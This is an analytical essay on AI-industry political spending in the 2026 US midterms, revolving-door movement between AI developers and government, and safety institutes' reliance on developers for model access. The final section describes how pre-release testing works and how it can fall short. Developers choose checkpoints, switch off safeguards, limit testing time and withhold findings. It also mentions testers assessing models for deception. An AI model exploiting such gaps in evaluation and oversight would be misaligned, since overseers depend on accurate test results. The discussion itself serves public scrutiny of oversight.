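Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry barely used them before 2025. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports, using data from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections. That figure excludes cryptocurrency money. Molly White, who runs the tracker, often gives a combined figure of $250 million for the two industries, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of it to crypto.

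Leading the Future, the largest AI election-spending network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network spends through Think Big to support Democrats and through American Mission to support Republicans.

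Fundraising totals for Leading the Future depend on whether they include its affiliates. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put Leading the Future's own fundraising at more than $75 million.

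Moore reports that Meta set aside $65 million for its own super PACs. The company aimed much of this effort at state elections, through committees such as the American Technology Excellence Project. This made sense because Meta was worried about state laws, and a state legislative seat costs far less to contest than a seat in Congress. Leading the Future also spent in the states, funding a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Tallies of congressional races leave out all of this spending, so they could show poor results for AI-funded groups even if those groups did well in state races.

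Public First, the third network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the affiliated nonprofit Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". The nonprofit opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws unless adequate national safeguards replace them. The network's super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

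*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. The restriction weakens the direct link between Anthropic and the election advertisements, but a group with $20 million for other work can more easily spend the rest of its donations on campaigns. Anthropic therefore also has a financial connection to election spending that could help it get the laws it prefers, even if those laws would burden it in some way.

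Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms at more than $180 million, including donations to groups that don't disclose their donors. Tech Influence Watch's figure of $79 million is lower because it counts what super PACs spent on races for Congress, not what donors gave.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

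The biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million, which made it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

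Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future removed a candidate who wrote a law it disliked, but the nominee it got holds a similar position, so it probably gained little on AI policy from the seat itself. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that the group did not celebrate the result, and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible.

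The attacks may still have reduced Bores's vote. Nobody can tell from one election how he would have done without either network's money, and his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The result is equally poor evidence that Public First's advertising worked.

Research gives some reason to think a primary was a sensible place to spend. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. The average effect on whom people supported in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade voters in primaries, where voters can't choose by party because the candidates share one. Most of the experiments tested mail, telephone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about the television advertising that a super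 PAC buys.

Many of the AI networks' advertisements did not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from American Mission that presented Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", so voters who liked it were not endorsing any AI policy. American Mission spent about $372,000 on the advertisement, and Gober won his nomination. If the money affected policy, it would have been because Gober was grateful or already agreed with Leading the Future.

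### The November results without crypto

Candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the time of White's first count after the 3 November election. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The table separates out the AI money in eleven notable general-election races, using figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and from Sataua.

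| Race | AI money | Sum | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and a pro-data-centre group for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8m | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | $1m | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
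| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 | Lost, as intended |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Lost, as intended |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
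| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger AI rules. About $9.8 million of the $11.5 million in the table went to the side that lost. But some of that money helped Marques and Buckhout in their primaries, which they won before losing in November.

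Party affiliation explains most of these results better than AI policy does. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans lost whether their AI money came from Leading the Future, an industry group, or Public First, a safety group.

South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money could backfire. Graham, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in July, supported building data centres. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a television advertisement that told voters data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Graham lost by about four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. Her support for data centres might have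 hurt her anyway, since voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, but the donations gave Andrews a simple way to attack that support.

The AI groups had already become cautious. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge the companies had underestimated the public's dislike of data centres. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

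### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A group that spends this way can have a high win rate without affecting any election. If it backs 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 93 winners even if its money has no effect.

One industry newsletter reported that candidates supported by Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White grouped the races by how close forecasters expected them to be and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which it had backed a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing candidates.

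A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the group spent its money. If eight of ten candidates with even chances won after receiving large sums, that would suggest the money had some effect, though the group might also have used private polling to pick likely winners.

Money spent on safe seats may still buy loyalty, because a legislator who was always going to win can be grateful for the help or want more of it next time. White thinks crypto groups support near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty. A win rate doesn't measure loyalty, so a low rate doesn't prove the money failed either.

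### What donors get from the winners

Campaign Legal Center argues that election spending can determine whether a new officeholder supports a bill that the donors oppose. Research on ordinary campaign donations has found little evidence of this. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The title refers to the puzzle of why donors don't spend much more if they can buy policies worth billions. Anthropic's 2025 lobbying spending was about 0.04% of the $7 billion a year in revenue it reported that October.

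In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch used share prices to test whether companies benefit from supporting winning candidates. They compared companies whose political committees had supported narrow winners with companies whose committees had supported narrow losers. The outcomes of very close elections are nearly random, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. Supporting a winner did not measurably increase a company's value.

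Donations seem to buy meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew they were meeting donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them depends on lobbyists getting meetings.

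These studies may understate what AI donors can achieve. A company's own political committee can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, while American Mission and its ally put $4.8 million behind Graham. The share-price study would also fail to detect any benefit that helped a whole industry equally, such as a law overriding state rules, because companies that had backed losing candidates would gain too.

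The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, Bloomberg Government reports. White House orders have affected AI companies faster than anything Congress has passed, so such a gift could matter more than dozens of donations in House races. In 2026, OpenAI still had a mixed experience with the administration, which limited the release of its new model a few months after the gift became public.

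### Can money deter legislators even when its candidates lose?

Leading the Future could influence Congress without winning elections if legislators feared that it would target them as it did Alex Bores. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, by the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013), explains that an interest group can offer a legislator a donation and also threaten to give a much larger sum to an opponent. If the legislator complies, the group doesn't have to spend the larger sum. The donations that researchers can see then account for only a small part of the group's influence, and the group may spend least where legislators fear it most.

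Suppose an industry group has $30 million, enough to spend $5 million each against any six legislators. If 50 legislators each think they might be among the six, the group may influence all 50 with the same money. The group needs to carry out the threat only often enough that legislators believe it.

Leading the Future's accounts would fit this theory. Axios found that it had $31 million available in July 2026, and by late October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races while holding $34 million across its network. But the same figures also fit a group that held back because it had noticed its support was hurting candidates. Its behaviour in private could help distinguish the two explanations, because a group using its savings as a threat would make sure legislators knew about them.

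The crypto industry's supporters believed election spending would deter politicians from opposing the industry. After Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake credited its own spending, and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The following year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, with votes from many Democrats. Fear may have swayed some of them, but others had supported similar rules before the election. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 should make such threats less convincing. White says much of these groups' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of their dominance.

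The Bores race showed legislators that sponsoring an AI safety bill might bring $8 million in attacks, but also $15 million in support. In Utah, the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate, won, and said he would keep working on AI policy. Bores and Fiefia persisted, but this doesn't rule out deterrence, because legislators who were frightened off would not have become known for sponsoring a bill.

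A more informative study would take legislators who had supported AI safety bills before Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and compare those likely to face a close primary with those in safe seats. If, hypothetically, support for such bills fell from 50% to 30% among legislators facing close primaries and from 50% to 45% among those in safe seats, the extra fall of 15 percentage points would suggest deterrence. That estimate would be too low if legislators in safe seats were also afraid, and it could be wrong if voters in close districts had changed their minds about AI.

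Documents could show the cause more directly. If a super PAC's representative warned a senator about a particular bill and the senator then withdrew support, the message would be strong evidence, especially if the senator had defended the bill until then. Testimony from staff who had advised against sponsoring a bill because of Leading the Future would also help, although they might exaggerate the threat to excuse an unpopular decision. Researchers will be able to compare recorded votes on the AI bills awaiting the new Congress with what members said before the spending began. They should examine Public First in the same way. If a legislator adopted Anthropic's preferred rules after opposing them, in order to keep Public First's support, that would be as much a sign of bought policy as abandoning a safety bill to avoid opposition from Leading the Future.

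## Do people who move between developers and government change its decisions?

Donations mostly seem to get companies meetings with officials, and a company can also get a meeting by hiring an official's former colleague. Governments hire from developers too, because few people elsewhere have built or tested a frontier model. Critics call this movement in both directions the revolving door. They have plenty of examples, but a job change doesn't by itself show that any decision was affected.

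### Four ways a move could matter

A move can affect government decisions through selection, job prospects, contacts or skill.

When a president who dislikes regulation appoints an investor who dislikes it too, policy follows an outlook that both held before the appointment. The investor might give the same advice even after selling all their shares.

An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, or may be especially tough to show their ability. After officials leave government, companies may pay them for access to their former colleagues. People who move from developers into government can also bring useful skills. For example, a tester who once built a model's safeguards may know how to get around them.

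| Mechanism | What would reveal it | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The official held the same views before the appointment | Appointing people with different backgrounds |
| Job prospects | The official treats a future employer differently from its rivals | A waiting period before taking the job |
| Contacts | The company loses access when the former official's old colleagues leave | A ban on lobbying the old office |
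| Skill | The recruit finds flaws that colleagues miss | Nothing, if the recruit stays out of decisions on the old employer |

### Lobbyists, financial regulators and patent examiners

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured how much contacts are worth to lobbyists. It tracked Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and compared the revenue they generated before and after that senator left office. When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact in the Senate but keeps the same expertise. Revenue fell by 24% as soon as the senator left, and the loss was long-lasting. It was larger when the senator had held more powerful committee positions.

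The other 76% could reflect skill or other contacts. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured what clients would pay for, so their result is good evidence that contacts are worth money to clients, but it doesn't show that the contacts changed any law.

Research on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient is more reassuring. Many lawyers leave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, for firms that defend the companies it sues. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, lawyers who later joined defence firms had won tougher outcomes than those who did not, which suggests they were not going easy on future employers. This may be because defence firms prefer to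 hire lawyers who have beaten them.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied the published CVs of American bank regulators in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014) and found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. The more likely explanation is that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable. If banks were instead rewarding leniency, they would probably have hired more regulators when enforcement was relaxed. But if strict rules make regulators more valuable, they may be tempted to make the rules complicated to raise their own value.

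*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality.

The difference may arise partly because an SEC lawyer's victory is public and advertises the lawyer's ability, while hardly anyone notices one generous patent decision. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a frontier model might impress every developer, but only if they hear about it. If only the institute and the company see the test results, the tester's position is closer to the patent examiner's.

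### David Sacks's investments and waivers

David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, found that he and the firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Many of these companies don't develop models.

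US law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that would directly affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes a White House memorandum of 5 March 2025 that waived Sacks's conflicts over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The waiver let him work on a rule for all crypto companies even if he owned part of some of them, but it didn't cover a contract with one named company. He later received a waiver for AI.

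Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis and were intended to let him profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators questioned the office's role and pointed out that the March memorandum mentions consulting the office but leaves the decision to the White House. The president had fired the office's director a month before the memorandum.

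Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work a year. Someone who worked every weekday from the inauguration would have reached that limit by late July, though a part-time employee can spread the days over a whole year. Senator Warren's office (2025) asked him in September how many days he had worked. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, complains that the rules rely on such employees to count their days in good faith.

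Sacks helped shape the policy most often linked to his conflict of interest, Trump's December 2025 order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Michigan Public reports that the idea was shelved the first few times Sacks proposed it, which suggests that he did not control policy. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for the order for months.

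Sacks's beliefs and his investments both favoured the order, so it doesn't reveal which motivated him. A federal rescue of failing AI companies is a better test, because it would protect investors but go against free-market beliefs. Sacks's posts on the subject don't settle his motive either. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession, which his critics took as preparation for a rescue.

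Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest mattered less to him than Sacks's judgment. Stricter ethics rules wouldn't address this objection, which is about who was chosen for the job.

Sacks kept his influence after he gave up the post. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, and an official said the call had "derailed" the order. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, although the draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory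 scheme.

Given the timing, late lobbying probably caused the postponement, but Sacks wasn't the only caller. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It also cites a source who gave Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason for the postponement. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) credits Sacks and Zuckerberg with key roles. Zuckerberg had never worked in the White House, so it was possible to reach the president without having held a post there. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days late.

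News reports differ on what to call Sacks after he left the post. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe him as a former official, Axios called him an AI adviser in May, and the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from around September 2026, still refers to a "top Trump adviser on AI". The distinction matters because conflict-of-interest law applies to officials. A private citizen who calls the president about an order needs no waiver and doesn't have to disclose investments.

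### Other White House advisers

Several of Sacks's colleagues also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House science office in 2025, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz and helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month to start an outside institution working on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Trump was considering at the time whether the government should take stakes in AI companies.

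Krishnan's old firm wanted light regulation and national rules, and the administration agreed. But Trump had promised to cut regulation before he appointed Krishnan, so the agreement is explained at least as well by Trump choosing someone who already shared his views as by any favour to the firm.

Dean Ball, whose plan for private certifiers was described earlier, advised the same White House in 2025. After Ball left, he and Frazier proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a model before its release. The May 2026 order would have created something similar, so Frazier is not a neutral judge of it. Ball and Sacks left the same administration and argued for different policies, which suggests that having worked there does not reliably predict what a former adviser will lobby for.

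The Washington Examiner reports that Jason Matheny, who held senior posts in President Biden's White House between March 2021 and June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had nothing on sale when Matheny left the White House, so officials were probably choosing people who shared their worries about AI rather than doing the company a favour.

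Matheny later had a more direct conflict of interest. While running RAND, whose work he said had informed the administration's AI policy, he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps choose the company's board. The trustees don't own shares in Anthropic, but they have a duty to help it succeed in its mission. Matheny resigned from the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

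### Staff of the British and American institutes

Both testing institutes recruited from developers early on. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. The American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and he gave up a seat on Anthropic's trust to take the job.

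These appointments could reflect the institutes' need for skilled staff, the spread of developers' ways of thinking into government, or both. People trained at the same few companies may look for the same dangers and overlook others. An institute could check for this by giving some models to a second team whose members have never worked at a developer and comparing the flaws each team found.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. In August 2024, under her leadership, the institute had signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its equal treatment of the two rivals is some evidence that it didn't favour her future employer, but it doesn't rule out that the institute was lenient with both.

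In April 2026 a candidate apparently lost the top job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then the name of the American institute, because he had worked at a developer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. A department official thanked Burns and gave no public reason beyond a change of direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

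If SAN is right, the department rejected Burns specifically for his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The department could have dealt with an ordinary conflict of interest by keeping Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models. By rejecting him, it also lost his help with other companies' models, in an office that was already losing directors quickly.

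### Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

Rishi Sunak was prime minister when Britain founded its AI institute and hosted the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. He left office in July 2024, and in October 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. Former British ministers had to ask a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, about such jobs. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic sets out the committee's reasoning in unusual detail.

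The committee looked for signs that the job was a reward and found none. Sunak had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other AI companies in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically. Sunak said the company had approached him only after he stopped leading the opposition. He promised to give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

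A search for decisions about one company would miss a decision that benefited all of them. As prime minister, Sunak chose to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation with the new institute, which suited every developer that might later have hired him. The committee did acknowledge that his policies could have benefited Anthropic indirectly. There is no evidence that he had a job in mind, and he had other reasons for the policy, including a wish to attract investment to Britain.

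The committee worried more about his contacts and inside knowledge. It attached five conditions:

- He must not use privileged information from his time in office.
- He must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it.
- He must not advise Anthropic on bids for government contracts or on contracts themselves.
- He must limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics that don't conflict with his time as prime minister.
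- He must not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Only the condition on privileged information has no end date. The other four lasted until two years after he left office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gives July 2024 as the month he left, so they expired in July 2026, about nine months after he started the job. As a member of Parliament, he remained under a separate ban on paid lobbying.

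Anthropic agreed in writing not to involve Sunak in lobbying and to have other staff deal with the government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered his Microsoft job in a parallel letter.

His contacts in government were also less useful once Labour had replaced his party, because his former ministers had left office, like the senators in Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' study. Anthropic may have valued his prestige and his contacts with foreign leaders more than his access to British ministers, and the conditions didn't restrict his dealings with other governments.

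### From California's expert report to Anthropic

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom set up an expert group to advise California on frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, helped lead it. The group published its final report in June 2025, and the state passed SB 53 three months later. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August, the company made him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

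Cuéllar now runs Anthropic's policy work and its relations with governments worldwide. He had advised California as an outside expert while running the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He joined the trust seven months after the California group's final report and took the Anthropic job nearly fourteen months after the report. Anthropic's announcement says he left the trust to take the job, and it mentions his role in the California group but no waiting period.

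The evidence that a future job influenced Cuéllar is weaker than the timing suggests. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, so it had good reason to want someone who had argued for similar ideas, even if he had never thought of working there. Cuéllar also led the group with two other academics, one of whom, Fei-Fei Li, was running her own AI company, World Labs. Anyone who suspects Cuéllar because of the job he took later should scrutinize Li's existing business at least as closely.

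Evidence of a favour would have to come from the report's drafting. The later job would look much more suspicious if Cuéllar had pressed, over his colleagues' objections, for a passage that Anthropic wanted and its rivals opposed. Records of when he and Anthropic first discussed any role would also help.

### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal means staying out of a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. New US federal officials must normally recuse themselves from matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A cooling-off period restricts what people may do after leaving government.

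Former US officials may never represent a company on a matter between specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally. Senior officials also can't lobby their old department for a year, and cabinet members and a few others face a two-year limit. These laws let a former official advise colleagues who do the lobbying. The lifetime ban also doesn't cover a testing standard for the whole AI industry, because that isn't a matter between specific parties. A junior official who helped write one could join a developer and contact the old office about it the next day.

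Sunak's conditions were stricter in one respect, because they limited the advice he could give inside the company. But a lobbying ban does not address shareholdings, which were part of the dispute over Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in the developer Mistral.

Long waiting periods have bigger drawbacks in AI than in most industries. The committee reasoned that Sunak's information had lost value in the 14 months since he left office because AI was changing so fast. Testers' skills go out of date for the same reason. If a government banned testers from working for any developer for two years after they left, they would return to the industry several generations of models behind. Suppose 60 qualified people apply for 20 posts and such a ban puts off 45 of them. The institute would have to hire all 15 who remained, and would still be five short.

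A government can find plenty of capable ministers and political advisers who have never worked for a developer, so a long ban on lobbying for them would do little harm. For testers, a narrower rule seems better. They could take a job at a developer straight away, but would have to stay out of its dealings with their old institute for a year or two. The institute would also have to take them off tests of a company's models as soon as they started discussing a job with that company.

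### The records that are missing

No reliable count exists of moves between frontier developers and the governments that oversee them. Birhane and colleagues counted news articles that mentioned the revolving door, but one famous appointment can produce fifty articles, while a junior tester's new job usually produces none. A list compiled from online CVs would omit people who don't publish theirs. It would also have to distinguish engineers from lobbyists, and people who left a developer from people who left its rivals.

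Even a perfect count of these moves wouldn't show whether they changed decisions. To find out, an institute would have to record who worked on each test, where they had worked before, what they found and where they went next. Ideally, it would also assign testers to models at random.

Suppose testers who used to work at one developer find serious flaws in 10% of their tests of its models and 30% of their tests of rivals' models, while their colleagues find flaws in 20% of both. That would suggest favouritism. If the former employees instead found flaws in 30% of their tests of their old company's models and 20% of their tests of rivals' models, inside knowledge would be the better explanation. But with only 20 tests in each group, the gap between 10% and 30% would be four tests, which chance could easily produce, so the British and American institutes would probably need to combine several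 years of results.

Researchers could use the same records to test whether job prospects influence testers, by comparing how testers treated their future employer and its rivals during their last year in government. The records should also cover testers who applied to a developer and didn't get the job, because hoping for it could have influenced them too. Senior US officials already have to tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job, so part of this information exists in confidential files.

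Meeting records could show how much contacts matter. If a developer employed former officials, and its meetings with their old ministry fell sharply whenever their former colleagues left while other companies' meetings did not, the developer had probably been relying on those contacts. Selection would be the hardest to measure, since governments don't appoint advisers at random. Researchers could start by collecting what each candidate for a post, including those passed over, had said about AI regulation before the appointment.

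## Does reliance on developers for access and expertise weaken the overseers?

A testing institute would depend on developers even if none of its staff had ever worked for one, because nobody can buy a frontier model before its release. The British and American institutes have to ask the developer for access, and a developer that disliked their last report can refuse. The US car-safety agency, as ABC News points out, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. It doesn't need carmakers' permission to get those cars because it can buy them from a dealer.

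### How a voluntary test works

Developers and testers agree on terms before testing begins. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

The developer chooses which version of a model to share with outside testers. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and the public may get a different one from the one tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the developer may change the model afterwards. A final candidate is closer to the released product, but the company has little time before launch to fix what testers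 find.

The developer also decides how much of its model the testers can examine. It can switch off safeguards so that testers learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. It can also show testers the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models with unedited chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

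Even good access is of little use if testing time is short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones.

After testing, the developer decides whether to fix the problems, delay the release or go ahead. It often also has a say in what the public learns. OpenAI said in its survey response that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

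Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard would help criminals do the same. But a company could also use its power to withhold findings to hide an embarrassing result. Suppose a tester runs ten tests and finds serious problems in three, and the company withholds two of those three results. Readers see one problem in eight tests and think the model is safer than it is. They would be harder to mislead if the tester could say that two results were missing.

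### Access for the British and American institutes since 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing of their next models. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access.

Private testers had similar complaints. A member of SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, commented on the 2024 forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that the group wanted to test models before release and would like the US government to mandate such access. The commenter was also disappointed by the companies' latest voluntary commitments, which said they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". METR was trying to lower expectations of its own work, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to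 claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Access improved later that year. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. After the August agreements, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. SecureBio now evaluates models for Anthropic. OpenAI says outside teams assessed GPT-5 for risks including deception, hacking ability and help with laboratory work. The teams used their own methods but agreed the scope with OpenAI, which treated the results as a supplement to its own tests.

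The British institute has a much larger budget than the American one, so it depends less on developers for expertise. But no budget would have gotten it access to a model that the developer wanted to keep private.

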